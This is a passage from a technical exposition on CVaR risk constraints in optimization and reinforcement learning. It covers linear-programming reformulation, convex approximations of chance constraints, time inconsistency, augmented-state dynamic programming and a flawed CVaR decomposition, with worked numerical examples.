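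One can impose several limits at different confidence levels, each with its own ν. A limit of 200 at α = 0.95 admits both policy B and the policy that costs 10,000 with probability 0.001. Adding a limit of 250 at α = 0.999 excludes the second policy but keeps B. Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev (2002), in *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints*, used several such limits to shape a portfolio's whole loss distribution, and demonstrated the method by maximising expected return on stocks from the S&P 100 index.

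### Sampled costs as linear inequalities

In practice the expectation in F usually comes from a sample. With N equally likely scenarios and costs c₁, …, c_N, the sampled constraint is

$$\nu+\frac{1}{N\varepsilon}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\max(c_k-\nu,0)\le\beta.$$

The maximum makes this inequality nonlinear. To remove it, one introduces a variable u_k for each scenario and requires

$$u_k\ge 0,\qquad u_k\ge c_k-\nu,\qquad \nu+\frac{1}{N\varepsilon}\sum_{k=1}^{N}u_k\le\beta.$$

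The first two conditions force u_k to be at least the overrun. A larger u_k only makes the last condition harder to meet, so there is no reason to set it above the overrun. If each c_k is a linear function of the decision, every condition is linear. If the objective is also linear, the problem is a linear program, which standard software solves to a global optimum even when it is very large.

Suppose a company ships a share x of its goods by a cheap route and the rest by an expensive one, and wants x to be as large as possible. It has five equally likely scenarios for the cost of delays, and it requires CVaR at α = 0.6 to be at most 45. The tail is then the worst Nε = 2 scenarios.

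| Scenario | All by the cheap route | All by the expensive route | Cost at x = 0.7 | Overrun at ν = 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 40 | 12 | 0 |
| 4 | 20 | 10 | 17 | 0 |
| 5 | 100 | 10 | 73 | 56 |

In scenario 4, for example, the cost is 20x + 10(1 − x), so the inequality is u₄ ≥ 10 + 10x − ν. The largest feasible share is x = 0.7. At ν = 17 the left side of the constraint is 17 + 56/2 = 45, which is also the average of the two highest costs, 73 and 17. At x = 0.8 those two costs are 82 and 18 and their average is 50, so no ν satisfies the constraint.

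The tail here depends on the decision. It consists of scenarios 3 and 5 when x is below 0.6, and scenarios 4 and 5 when x is above 0.6. We can write the linear program without knowing in advance which scenarios will be in the tail. Without ν, we could require every pair of scenarios to have an average cost of at most 45, which takes ten inequalities. That approach soon becomes impractical, because with 1,000 scenarios and ε = 0.05 there are about 10⁸⁵ possible groups of 50. For the same problem, the formula needs 1,001 extra variables and 2,001 inequalities.

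The saving comes from linear programming duality. The worst-case form of CVaR, in which an adversary reweights the scenarios within caps, is a linear program, and its dual is the minimisation over ν and the u_k. The variable ν is the dual variable for the constraint that the weights sum to 1, and each u_k is the dual variable for the cap on one scenario's weight.

Rockafellar and Uryasev stress that the reduction works for any distribution that can be sampled, normal or not. According to the abstract of a talk, *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk*, a 700 MHz personal computer could solve a problem with 1,000 financial instruments and 20,000 scenarios in less than a minute.

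### Where convexity holds and where it fails

In the portfolio problem, F is jointly convex in the decision and ν because the cost in each scenario is a convex function of the decision and the probabilities of the scenarios don't depend on the decision. The first condition makes the overrun jointly convex, and averaging with fixed probabilities preserves that convexity. Any local optimum is therefore global if the problem minimizes a convex objective over a convex set of decisions. The 2002 paper calls the independence of the probabilities "essential for key results about convexity".

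A policy in reinforcement learning breaks that second condition because it changes the probability of each episode. F is still convex in ν for a fixed policy, and it is linear in the episode probabilities for a fixed ν. CVaR is the minimum of these linear functions over all ν, which makes it concave in the probabilities. This is why tossing a coin between two acceptable policies can break a CVaR limit. In the earlier example, the steady policy meets the limit of 50 only at ν = 50 and the risky one only at ν = 0, so no single ν works for both.

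The same effect can trap a local search. Let the steady policy cost 50 in every episode, as before, and let the risky one cost 100 with probability 0.02 and nothing otherwise. At α = 0.95 their CVaRs are 50 and 40. An investor who could put a share x into the risky option within every episode would have a CVaR of 50 − 10x, which falls steadily as x grows. An agent that instead picks the risky policy for a whole episode with probability q has a different curve:

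| q | Best ν | CVaR at α = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 60 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 69 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 49.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 |

Suppose the limit is 45, both policies earn the same reward, and the agent starts at q = 0.1. A small increase in q raises CVaR, so gradient steps push q down to 0. The agent stays there, with a CVaR of 50, however high λ rises. Policies with q above about 0.995 meet the limit, but a local search would have to pass through policies with higher CVaR to reach them.

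This example has a single parameter and no neural network. A network adds non-convexity, which rules out a global guarantee even for a limit on the mean. So Chow and colleagues prove only that their algorithm for a CVaR constraint converges to a locally optimal policy. The algorithm uses sampled episodes to update ν along with the policy and λ.

Some of the structure survives, since ν is only one number. For any fixed ν, the constraint rearranges to

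$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\max(C-\nu,0)\big]\le\varepsilon(\beta-\nu),$$

which is an ordinary expected-cost constraint with the overrun as the cost. In principle, one can solve this problem for a grid of values of ν and keep the best policy. The overrun of a whole episode is not a sum of separate costs for each step, however, so the agent's state must also record the cost accumulated so far.

In *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) use this split to maximise the CVaR of total reward, without a constraint. They divide the extra part of the state into a grid, compute the best policy for every starting value in one run, and then search over the single outer number. The result approximates the global optimum, with an error bound that depends on the grid spacing. The method relies on a table of states, which limits it to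 fairly small problems. They also note that Haskell and Jain's earlier approach, which optimises how often the agent visits each augmented state, leads to a non-convex program that must be approximated by a sequence of linear ones.

Constrained problems become easier if the risk measure applies to single steps. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, pool the rewards from all time steps, with less weight on later ones, and limit the tail of that pool. With ν fixed, each step's reward is computed with a new formula, and any standard algorithm for expected-reward constraints will work. They prove that the Lagrangian problem has the same optimal value as the original if, for every ν in a region around the best one, some policy meets all the limits with some margin. With a neural policy, the two values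 differ by an amount that shrinks as the network becomes more flexible. The guarantee does not cover the tail of whole-episode cost, because many steps of moderate cost can add up to a disastrous total even if no single step is extreme within the pool.

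## CVaR as a convex, conservative substitute for a limit on failure probability

Many safety requirements are chance constraints, for example that the cost may exceed 100 in at most 5% of episodes. A CVaR limit of 100 at α = 0.95 guarantees this, because CVaR, the average of the worst 5% of costs, is never below VaR, the point where that tail begins. Engineers therefore often use CVaR in place of a chance constraint that is hard to optimize. However, a CVaR limit also rejects some decisions that meet the original requirement.

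### Why chance constraints are hard to optimize

The probability of exceeding the limit is the mean of an indicator that is 1 if C > β and 0 otherwise. Suppose a designer adjusts a decision x slightly and recomputes the cost in 1,000 sampled scenarios. Unless the cost in some scenario crosses the limit, no indicator changes, so the estimated probability stays the same. If the cost crosses in one scenario, the estimate jumps by 0.001. The slope of the estimate is therefore zero almost everywhere, so a gradient method cannot use it to decide how to change x. Royset (2021), in *Gradients and Subgradients of Buffered Failure Probability*, notes this loss of continuity for any finite set of scenarios.

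The set of acceptable decisions may also split into separate pieces. Suppose a heater must keep one setting x all year, and the cost measures how far the temperature is outside its safe range, with negative values being safe. The cost is 3 − x on the coldest 4% of days, x − 2 on the hottest 4%, and −1 on all others. Settings up to 2 fail only on the cold days and settings of 3 or more fail only on the hot days, but settings in between fail on both, or 8% of the time. If the cost may exceed 0 with probability at most ε = 0.05, the acceptable settings are x ≤ 2 and x ≥ 3, even though the cost on each day is a linear function of x.

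With 1,000 scenarios and ε = 0.05, the optimizer must choose which 50 scenarios may violate the constraint. *ALSO-X and ALSO-X+* (Jiang and Xie, 2020) notes that such problems are NP-hard in general. Even checking whether one decision meets the limit on failure probability can be difficult. *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* (Nemirovski and Shapiro, 2006) cites a proof that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can accurately compute the probability for a linear constraint with uniformly distributed coefficients. Normally distributed coefficients are one of the few easy cases.

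In reinforcement learning, the violation probability is usually a smooth function of a stochastic policy's parameters, and the score-function method can estimate its gradient with the indicator as the cost. Engineers favor CVaR mainly for its convexity, but this is no reason to prefer it for learned policies, because CVaR loses convexity once the decision changes the episode probabilities. The indicator still has the weakness that it gives no signal until an episode exceeds the limit, and then none about the size of the excess. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, object to the indicator mainly because this signal is so sparse.

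### From the indicator to CVaR

Nemirovski and Shapiro start by replacing the indicator with a convex function above it. Let ψ be a convex function that is never negative and never decreases, with ψ(0) = 1 and ψ(z) > 1 for every positive z. Then ψ(z) is at least 1 whenever z ≥ 0 and at least 0 otherwise. Dividing the excess C − β by a positive scale t does not change its sign, so for every t > 0

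$$\mathbb{P}(C>\beta)\le\mathbb{E}\Big[\psi\Big(\frac{C-\beta}{t}\Big)\Big].$$

If the right-hand side is at most ε for some t, the chance constraint holds. Multiplying by t and searching for the best scale turns this into

$$\inf_{t>0}\Big(t\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\psi\Big(\frac{C-\beta}{t}\Big)\Big]-t\varepsilon\Big)\le 0.$$

The multiplication makes the expression in brackets jointly convex in t and the decision if the cost in each scenario is convex in the decision. The designer can then optimize the scale t together with the decision instead of fixing it in advance.

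It remains to choose ψ. A lower ψ gives a tighter bound. Let a be the slope of ψ just to the right of 0. If a is zero, ψ is at least 1 everywhere and the bound is useless. If a is positive, convexity keeps ψ above the line 1 + az, and ψ is never negative, so ψ(z) ≥ max(1 + az, 0). This lower function also meets all the conditions. Changing a has the same effect as changing t, so one can set a = 1. The best choice is

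$$\psi^*(z)=\max(1+z,0).$$

With this choice, t times ψ* becomes max(C − β + t, 0). Writing ν for β − t, the constraint requires some ν with

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\nu,0)\big]\le\varepsilon(\beta-\nu),$$

which is the Rockafellar–Uryasev form of the condition that CVaR is at most β.

After dividing both sides by β − ν, the constraint requires an average score of at most ε across episodes. An episode scores 0 if its cost is at most ν. Above ν, the score rises linearly with cost, passing 1 at β. Policy B costs 250 with probability 0.04 and nothing otherwise. With β = 100 and ν = 0, each costly episode scores 2.5, so the average is 0.10, and no other ν gives a lower average. The policy therefore satisfies the CVaR constraint only if ε is at least 0.10, even though it exceeds the limit in just 4% of episodes.

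Rockafellar and Royset (2010), in *On buffered failure probability in design and optimization of structures*, proposed this smallest average count as a safety measure in its own right and called it the buffered failure probability. Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev (2018), in *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions*, describe it as roughly the share of worst outcomes whose average equals the threshold. For policy B, the worst 10% of episodes average 100. Limiting the buffered probability to ε is equivalent to limiting CVaR to β.

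### In what sense CVaR is the tightest bound

For a single constraint, the derivation proves that CVaR is the least conservative bound obtainable from a function ψ of this kind. *On safe tractable approximations of chance constraints* (Nemirovski, 2012) limits the claim to this family. If several constraints must hold together, no single ψ is best. The designer can apply CVaR to the largest excess among them or split ε between them in advance.

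ALSO-X, a method outside this family that Jiang and Xie analyse, can do better than CVaR. It sets a target for the objective and finds the decision that meets the target with the smallest average excess over β. If that decision's true violation probability is at most ε, the method tightens the target, and otherwise it relaxes the target. Jiang and Xie prove that the result is never worse than the CVaR solution when the costs and the set of decisions are both convex. ALSO-X can do worse when the set of decisions is not convex, as in their example with a yes-or-no decision, where CVaR finds the optimum and ALSO-X finds no acceptable decision. *ALSO-X#* (2023) refines the method by minimizing the CVaR expression instead of the average excess. Jiang and Xie's proof does not cover neural policies, which do not satisfy its convexity conditions.

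### The Bernstein and Cantelli bounds

Nemirovski and Shapiro also study ψ(z) = eᶻ, which gives a looser bound that they call the Bernstein approximation. If we take logarithms and write γ for 1/t, the condition becomes a limit of β on entropic VaR.

The looser bound can be much easier to compute. If the cost is a sum of independent terms, the logarithm in entropic VaR splits into a sum with one simple piece per term. CVaR needs the distribution of the whole sum, which rarely has a closed form, and Nemirovski considers simulation "completely impractical" for very small ε. The Bernstein bound takes no more work at ε = 10⁻⁶ than at 0.05, but it requires independent terms with light tails. Independence seldom holds in reinforcement learning, because the cost of one step in an episode usually depends on earlier steps through the state.

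Cantelli's inequality needs only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the cost. For any d > 0,

$$\mathbb{P}(C\ge\mu+d)\le\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+d^2}.$$

Setting d = β − μ and requiring the right-hand side to be at most ε gives

$$\mu+\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}}\le\beta.$$

At ε = 0.05, the mean must be at least 4.36 standard deviations below the limit. Tangri and Calliess train policies under the squared form of this condition, (1/ε − 1)σ² ≤ (β − μ)². They also require μ ≤ β, because the squared form alone would accept a policy whose mean is far above the limit.

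Every policy that passes the Cantelli test also passes the CVaR test at the same ε and β. The adversary from the worst-case form of CVaR shows why. It multiplies the probability of each outcome by a factor L between 0 and 1/ε, and L averages 1. For the worst such L, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)-\mu=\mathbb{E}\big[(L-1)(C-\mu)\big]\le\sigma\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[L^2]-1}\le\sigma\sqrt{\frac1\varepsilon-1}.$$

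The last step holds because L² is never more than L/ε, whose mean is 1/ε. VaR is never above CVaR, so the sets of acceptable policies are nested:

$$\{\text{Cantelli holds}\}\subseteq\{\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\le\beta\}\subseteq\{\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha\le\beta\}.$$

Tangri and Calliess derive the same nesting from the known result that the Cantelli expression is the highest CVaR, and also the highest VaR, among all distributions with the given mean and variance. The Bernstein set also lies inside the CVaR set, but neither it nor the Cantelli set always contains the other. Policy B needs a limit of about 224 under Cantelli and 243 under Bernstein. For a normally distributed cost, Cantelli requires the higher limit, at 4.36 standard deviations above the mean compared with 2.45 for Bernstein.

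Because the Cantelli test uses the variance, it penalizes unusually low episode costs as well as high ones. A policy with a cost of 100 in every episode passes with a limit of 150. If the cost is instead 100 in half the episodes and zero in the rest, the mean and standard deviation are both 50, and the policy needs a limit of 268 even though its cost never exceeds 100. However, the test uses every episode in the batch, which makes its estimates steadier than tail averages when most episodes have some cost.

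### How much probability the bounds give away

When CVaR at ε = 0.05 equals the limit, the probability of exceeding the limit depends on the shape of the tail.

Let the cost be exponential with mean m, so that P(C > z) = e^(−z/m). Above any level, the average further cost is again m. CVaR is therefore VaR + m, and

$$\mathbb{P}(C>\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha+m)=\varepsilon\,e^{-1}.$$

This is 1.8% at ε = 0.05. A Pareto cost has a heavier tail, with P(C > z) = (z₀/z)^k for z above a minimum z₀, where k is the tail index. For k > 1, costs above any level z average zk/(k − 1), so CVaR is VaR times k/(k − 1), and

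$$\mathbb{P}\Big(C>\frac{k}{k-1}\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha\Big)=\varepsilon\Big(\frac{k-1}{k}\Big)^{k}.$$

At k = 2, CVaR is twice VaR, and the probability that the cost exceeds CVaR is ε/4, or 1.25%. At k = 1.1, that probability is 0.36%. For a normal cost, CVaR is 2.06 standard deviations above the mean by the formula in Norton and colleagues, and the probability of exceeding it is 2.0%.

The table gives the true exceedance probability when each constraint holds with equality at ε = 0.05. A chance constraint would allow 5% in every row.

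| Cost distribution | CVaR | Bernstein | Cantelli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.0% | 0.72% | 0.0007% |
| Exponential | 1.8% | 0.32% | 0.47% |
| Pareto, tail index 2 | 1.25% | no finite limit passes | no finite limit passes |

The Pareto cost fails the last two tests at any limit because its variance and exponential moments are infinite. CVaR needs only a finite mean.

No single correction factor works for all distributions. With a limit of 200, policy B and a policy whose cost is always 200 both meet the CVaR constraint exactly. Policy B exceeds the limit in 4% of episodes, close to the 5% allowed, while the other policy never exceeds it. The gap matters less when the cost is an average of many independent terms. *Minimization of a Class of Rare Event Probabilities and Buffer Probabilities* (2019) proves that, under certain conditions, the buffered and ordinary probabilities fall at the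 same exponential rate as terms are added.

### What the conservatism buys and costs

CVaR allows fewer violations when the violations are larger, and it responds to near misses. Chaudhuri, Kramer and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Risk-Based Engineering Design Optimization*, point out that a failure probability counts a structure loaded just below its strength as safe, whereas the buffered probability takes such loads into account. This also makes the result less sensitive to the exact failure threshold, which is often uncertain.

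A drawback of CVaR is that it depends on how the designer expresses the cost. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that the failure probability is the same whether the cost is (load − strength) or (load/strength − 1), since both define the same failures. CVaR can rank designs differently under the two costs.

The CVaR limit rejects some good decisions. In the heater example, CVaR at α = 0.95 is at least 0.5 for every x, so a CVaR limit of 0 rejects every setting, although many settings fail on only 4% of days. If a small failure does as much damage as a large one, the only safety benefit of rejecting these settings is a failure rate lower than required. Tangri and Calliess acknowledge the same drawback in their stricter constraint, which in one set of trials led to violation rates between a quarter and half of the threshold. They distinguish the slack in the inequality, which a tighter bound can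 reduce, from the slack left by an optimizer that stops inside the permitted region, which a tighter bound cannot reduce.

The simplest remedy is to increase ε, the CVaR tail fraction. To allow a true exceedance probability of 5%, the designer would set ε to 12.5% for a normal cost, 13.6% for an exponential one and 20% for a Pareto cost with tail index 2. In practice the distribution is unknown and changes with the decision, so the designer has to solve the problem, measure the violation rate by simulation, adjust ε and repeat. *Chance Constraint Tuning for Optimal Power Flow* (Hou and Roald, 2020) uses a similar loop for electricity grids, tuning a parameter until the violation probability reaches its target.

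Nemirovski and Shapiro tested retuning with the Bernstein bound on an invented portfolio of cash and 64 risky assets. They sought the highest profit that the portfolio would fall short of with probability at most 5%. The original bound gave a profit of 5.9%, and the portfolio fell short of it in only 0.2% of 10,000 simulations. Raising ε to 0.3 increased the profit to 6.9%, and the portfolio fell short in 4.3% of simulations. They estimated that no portfolio could exceed 8.0% under the 5% limit.

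After retuning, the inequality guarantees only that the failure probability is at most the enlarged ε, and the evidence for the 5% limit comes from the simulations. Relying on simulations works when violations are common enough to count. For a target of one in a million, 10,000 episodes would probably contain no violations, even if the true rate were ten times the target. In reinforcement learning, each adjustment of ε also requires further training and a fresh set of test episodes for the new policy.

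*Sequential Convex Approximations to Joint Chance Constrained Programs* (Hong, Yang and Zhang) instead keeps the original ε and solves a sequence of convex problems. According to Jiang and Xie, such methods often stop at a stationary point, where no small change helps, and it is not known whether that point is better than the CVaR solution.

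## Why step-by-step planning fails for the CVaR of a whole episode

Many reinforcement learning algorithms rest on dynamic programming, which finds the best action in every state at the last step of an episode, then works backwards, choosing the best action at each earlier step given what will follow. This works for the mean because the mean cost of an episode is the average of the mean costs after each possible first step, so lowering any one of them lowers the mean for the whole episode. Lowering the CVaR after one first step does not always lower the CVaR of the whole episode.

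### Time inconsistency

Suppose a fair coin sends the agent left or right. Going left costs 100. Going right offers a choice between a certain cost of 20 and a gamble that costs 0 or 30 with equal probability. At ε = 0.5, the worst half of episodes are those that go left, so CVaR before the toss is 100 whichever option the agent plans to take. The gamble has the lower mean cost, 57.5 against 60 for the whole episode, so the agent plans to gamble. After the coin sends it right, the CVaR of the remaining cost is 20 for the certain option and 30 for the gamble, so an agent that recalculates at this point abandons its plan and takes the certain option.

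Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, call a problem time-consistent if its original solution is still optimal when the problem is solved again later, after some outcomes are known. Shapiro and Pichler (2016), in *Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs*, trace the idea to Richard Bellman but find it rather vague, because it doesn't specify which criterion to apply at the later stages. In the coin example, the agent reused ε = 0.5 after the toss, although the original problem set ε only for whole episodes.

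The tie before the toss is not essential. If left costs 0 instead of 100, the ranking reverses outright:

| CVaR at ε = 0.5 | Certain 20 | Gamble on 0 or 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the toss, if left costs 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Before the toss, if left costs 0 | 20 | 15 |
| After the coin sends the agent right | 20 | 30 |

When left costs 0 and the agent plans to take the certain 20, the worst half of episodes are those that go right. Switching to the gamble lowers the average cost of that half from 20 to 15. After the toss, CVaR at the same ε covers only the worst half of the episodes that go right, in which the gamble always costs 30.

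A limit on CVaR has the same problem. With a limit of 15, a plan to gamble meets the limit before the toss, but if the agent applies the limit again after going right, neither option meets it.

CVaR can also fail to penalize avoidable costs. *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (Bäuerle and Ott, 2011; average value-at-risk is another name for CVaR) gives an example in which an unlucky first step leads to a discounted cost of 0.4. At ε = 0.5, CVaR is 0.4 whether or not the agent incurs an avoidable cost of 0.2 after a lucky first step.

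### Mixtures and linear programming

A policy can meet the CVaR limit after either outcome of a coin toss and still exceed it over the whole episode. In the earlier example, the steady and risky policies each had a CVaR of 50 at α = 0.95, but choosing between them with a fair coin gave a CVaR of 62.5. The result is the same whether the environment or the agent tosses the coin.

This rules out the standard exact method for expected-cost constraints, which is linear programming. Its variables x(s, a) are the average discounted number of times per episode that the agent takes action a in state s. If μ(s) is the probability of starting in s and p(s | s′, a′) is the probability of moving there from s′ after action a′, the problem is

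$$\max_{x\ge 0}\ \sum_{s,a}r(s,a)\,x(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{s,a}c(s,a)\,x(s,a)\le\beta,$$

$$\sum_a x(s,a)=\mu(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}p(s\mid s',a')\,x(s',a')\quad\text{for every }s.$$

The last condition makes visits to each state consistent with visits to the states before it. If we choose at random between two policies at the start of each episode, we average their x and therefore their mean costs, so the acceptable policies form a convex set.

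A CVaR limit breaks this convexity, and x does not determine CVaR. Suppose an episode has two steps, and a risky action incurs a cost of 10 each time the agent takes it. One policy tosses a coin to decide whether to take the risky action at both steps or at neither. Another takes it exactly once and tosses a coin to decide when. Both take it at each step with probability one half, so they have the same x and the same undiscounted mean cost of 10. However, at α = 0.95, the first policy's CVaR is 20 and the second's is 10.

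Randomising never helps an agent that only minimises CVaR. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) use this fact in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* to restrict their search to deterministic policies. Randomising can help, however, when an agent maximises reward subject to a CVaR limit. Suppose one policy always has a cost of 0 and a reward of 0, while another always has a cost of 100 and a reward of 1,000. With a CVaR limit of 50 at α = 0.95, only the first is acceptable by itself. An agent that uses the second in a random 2.5% of episodes, and the first in the rest, has a CVaR of exactly 50 and an average reward of 25.

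### Adding the accumulated cost to the state

Bäuerle and Ott restored dynamic programming by changing what the agent keeps track of. Under the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, minimising CVaR means minimising over both the policy and ν, and the order doesn't matter. They therefore fix ν, find the policy with the smallest average overrun, and then search over ν.

For fixed ν, the agent needs to know how much more cost it can incur before the total passes ν. Call this remaining allowance b. It starts at ν, and the pair (s, b) is the augmented state. Let $W_n(s,b)$ be the smallest achievable average overrun with n steps to go. If no steps remain, the overrun is whatever the agent has spent beyond its allowance. Otherwise the agent chooses the action with the best average continuation:

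$$W_0(s,b)=\max(-b,0),\qquad W_{n+1}(s,b)=\min_a\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[W_n\Big(s',\frac{b-c}{\gamma}\Big)\,\Big|\,s,a\Big].$$

Here c is the cost of the current step and s′ is the next state. Without discounting, the new allowance is simply b − c. With discounting, the division by γ re-expresses the allowance in the units of the next step, where costs count for less. For an episode of N steps that starts in s₀, the lowest achievable CVaR is

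$$\min_\nu\Big(\nu+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}W_N(s_0,\nu)\Big).$$

Bäuerle and Ott prove that the agent needs no information about the past beyond s and b. They assume bounded, nonnegative costs and technical conditions that ensure an optimal policy exists. They also treat episodes of unlimited length.

In the coin example with a left branch that costs 0, an agent using this method reaches the choice with its whole allowance ν.

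| ν | Overrun, certain 20 | Average overrun, gamble | Better option | ν + W/ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 15 | gamble | 15 |
| 5 | 15 | 12.5 | gamble | 17.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | either | 20 |
| 15 | 5 | 7.5 | certain | 20 |
| 20 | 0 | 5 | certain | 20 |
| 25 | 0 | 2.5 | certain | 25 |

The best threshold is ν = 0, which gives a CVaR of 15, and the agent plans to gamble. If it recalculates after the toss with its allowance of 0, it compares overruns of 20 and 15 and keeps to its plan. Bäuerle and Ott therefore suggest a time-consistent interpretation of CVaR, in which the decision-maker expresses risk aversion by fixing ν rather than α.

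The last column is not a convex function of ν. It rises from 15 to 20, stays level, and rises again. It would be convex for a fixed policy, but the best policy changes with ν. A local search starting at ν = 15 finds no improvement in either direction, so an exact method has to search the whole range of ν.

With a limit on CVaR, the same augmentation makes linear programming possible again for each fixed ν, with variables x(s, b, a), provided b takes finitely many values. With 1,000 ordinary states and 500 values of b, the program has 500,000 augmented states, and the designer must solve it again for each ν.

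The main objection to the method is the size of the augmented problem, since b is in principle continuous and unbounded. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* points out that learning is also slow, because the only cost signal is the overrun at the end of the episode. Actor-critic algorithms, which learn a policy and a cost estimate together, can take b as an extra input to a neural network. Many practical algorithms leave b out and learn a simpler policy. Such a policy has to make the same choice whether the allowance is 5 or 15, although the table shows that the better option differs.

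### Nested risk measures

One can also keep the ordinary state and change what is measured. A static risk measure applies once, to the cost of the whole episode. A nested measure applies again at every step, to the risk of everything that follows. Ruszczyński (2010), in *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes*, derived dynamic programming equations for such measures, along with algorithms to solve them. For nested CVaR, the equation is

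$$V(s)=\min_a\Big(c(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(V(s')\mid s,a\big)\Big).$$

This is the usual equation with CVaR in place of the mean. It is time-consistent because the agent ranks its options at each state by the same number used to calculate the values of earlier states. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz show that an optimal policy then needs only the current state and can use the same decision rule at every step of an endless task.

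The drawback is that nested CVaR differs from static CVaR and is often far more pessimistic. For example, an accident might cost 100 and happen only if ten steps in a row each go wrong, each with probability 0.05. This occurs in about one in ten trillion episodes, so the static CVaR at α = 0.95 is practically zero. The nested CVaR is 100. At the last step, the worst 5% of outcomes is the accident, so the value there is 100. One step earlier, the worst 5% is reaching that state, so the value is again 100, and the same holds at every step back to the start.

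Nested CVaR can also understate static CVaR. Suppose a fair coin decides between a certain cost of 50 and a gamble that costs 100 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. At ε = 0.5, the gamble has a CVaR of 20 and the certain branch has a CVaR of 50. The worst half of the coin's outcomes is the certain branch, so the nested CVaR is 50. But the worst half of all episodes consists of the 5% that cost 100 and 45% that cost 50, which gives a static CVaR of 55. A nested limit of 50 therefore does not guarantee that the static CVaR stays at or below 50.

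The entropic risk measure avoids the conflict when there is no discounting, as the equations in Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz show. It depends on the mean of an exponential, and the exponential of a total cost is a product with one factor per step, so the calculation can proceed step by step without changing the result. But the entropic measure isn't coherent. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz consider measures of the whole episode somewhat easier to interpret than nested ones, and a safety requirement such as "the worst 5% of trips" refers to whole episodes.

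### A decomposition that failed

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, proposed a different augmented state for minimising static CVaR. The agent tracks a tail fraction y, which changes during the episode, instead of the accumulated cost. Since y lies between 0 and 1, it is easy to divide into a grid. A single run was also meant to find the best policy for every starting tail fraction.

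The method builds on a correct formula for a fixed policy. Suppose an episode passes through state s with probability $p_s$, and let $\zeta_s$ be the share of the tail that passes through s. Then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\max_{\zeta}\ \sum_s\zeta_s\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-y_s}(C\mid s),\qquad y_s=\frac{\varepsilon\,\zeta_s}{p_s}\le 1,$$

where the shares add up to 1. The adversary from the worst-case form of CVaR decides how to divide the tail among the states, and $y_s$ is the fraction of the episodes through s that falls in the tail. This explains the reversal in the coin example. With a left branch that costs 0, the whole tail lies on the right, so the correct tail fraction there is 1 and not 0.5.

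To find the best policy, the agent must choose a policy before the adversary chooses ζ. The 2015 algorithm reverses this order by choosing the best action in each state for each possible ζ, and then taking the worst ζ. Hau and colleagues showed that the two orders can give different answers.

In their counterexample, ε = 0.5 and the episode starts in one of two states with equal probability. The costs given here are 100 minus their rewards. In the first state, action 1 costs 150 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, while action 2 always costs 100. The second state always costs 90.

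| Share of the tail in the first state | Value under action 1 | Value under action 2 | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 0.4 | 114 | 94 | 94 |
| 0.6 | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| 1 | 60 | 100 | 60 |

Each policy's CVaR is the highest number in its column, 114 for action 1 and 100 for action 2, so the lowest achievable CVaR is 100. The algorithm instead computes this minimum as 96, the highest number in the last column. If the limit were 98, the algorithm would wrongly classify it as achievable.

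The proof assumed a saddle point, meaning that taking the minimum and the maximum in either order gives the same value. Minimax theorems guarantee this when the minimised function is convex in the policy, in which case the agent can close any gap between the two values by randomising. CVaR is concave in the outcome probabilities, so randomising does not close the gap here.

A finer grid for y does not remove the error, which can lead to a bad policy as well as a wrong CVaR estimate. In another example by Hau and colleagues, the algorithm calculates an average reward of 100 over the worst half of episodes. The policy it selects achieves 0, and a different action would achieve 50. They show that the shortfall can be arbitrarily large. Several later papers had used the faulty result, including one on motion planning for automated vehicles. The error affects neither the evaluation of a policy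 that ignores y nor methods that track accumulated cost, such as Bäuerle and Ott's.

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, traced the failure to inconsistent values of y. In the example where the algorithm reports 100, its policy takes action 2 in one state if y is at most 0.5, and action 1 otherwise. The algorithm assumes that the agent arrives there with y = 0.5 and takes action 2. But if the agent takes action 2, the worst half of episodes are exactly those that pass through this state, so the correct y is 1, for which the policy prescribes action 1. They prove that such errors can make a policy look safer than it is, but never riskier.

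Godbout and Durand also proved that no algorithm can produce the promised single policy that is optimal for all starting tail fractions. In the same example, the best policies for starting fractions of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach the same state with y = 0.5, but each needs a different action there. They therefore recommend training a separate policy for each target level.

A similar decomposition does work for VaR. Suppose the cost may exceed some level z in at most 5% of episodes, and the episode starts in either of two states with equal probability. The planner can allow a 2% chance of exceeding z from one state and 8% from the other, find the best action for each allowance, and then try other divisions. The planner chooses both the division and the actions, so the problem contains two minimisations and their order does not matter. For CVaR, the adversary chooses the division. Hau and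 colleagues prove that the VaR method finds an optimal policy for episodes of any fixed length. They also found that a published decomposition for entropic VaR gives the wrong value even for a fixed policy.

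## Policy-gradient and actor-critic algorithms for a CVaR constraint

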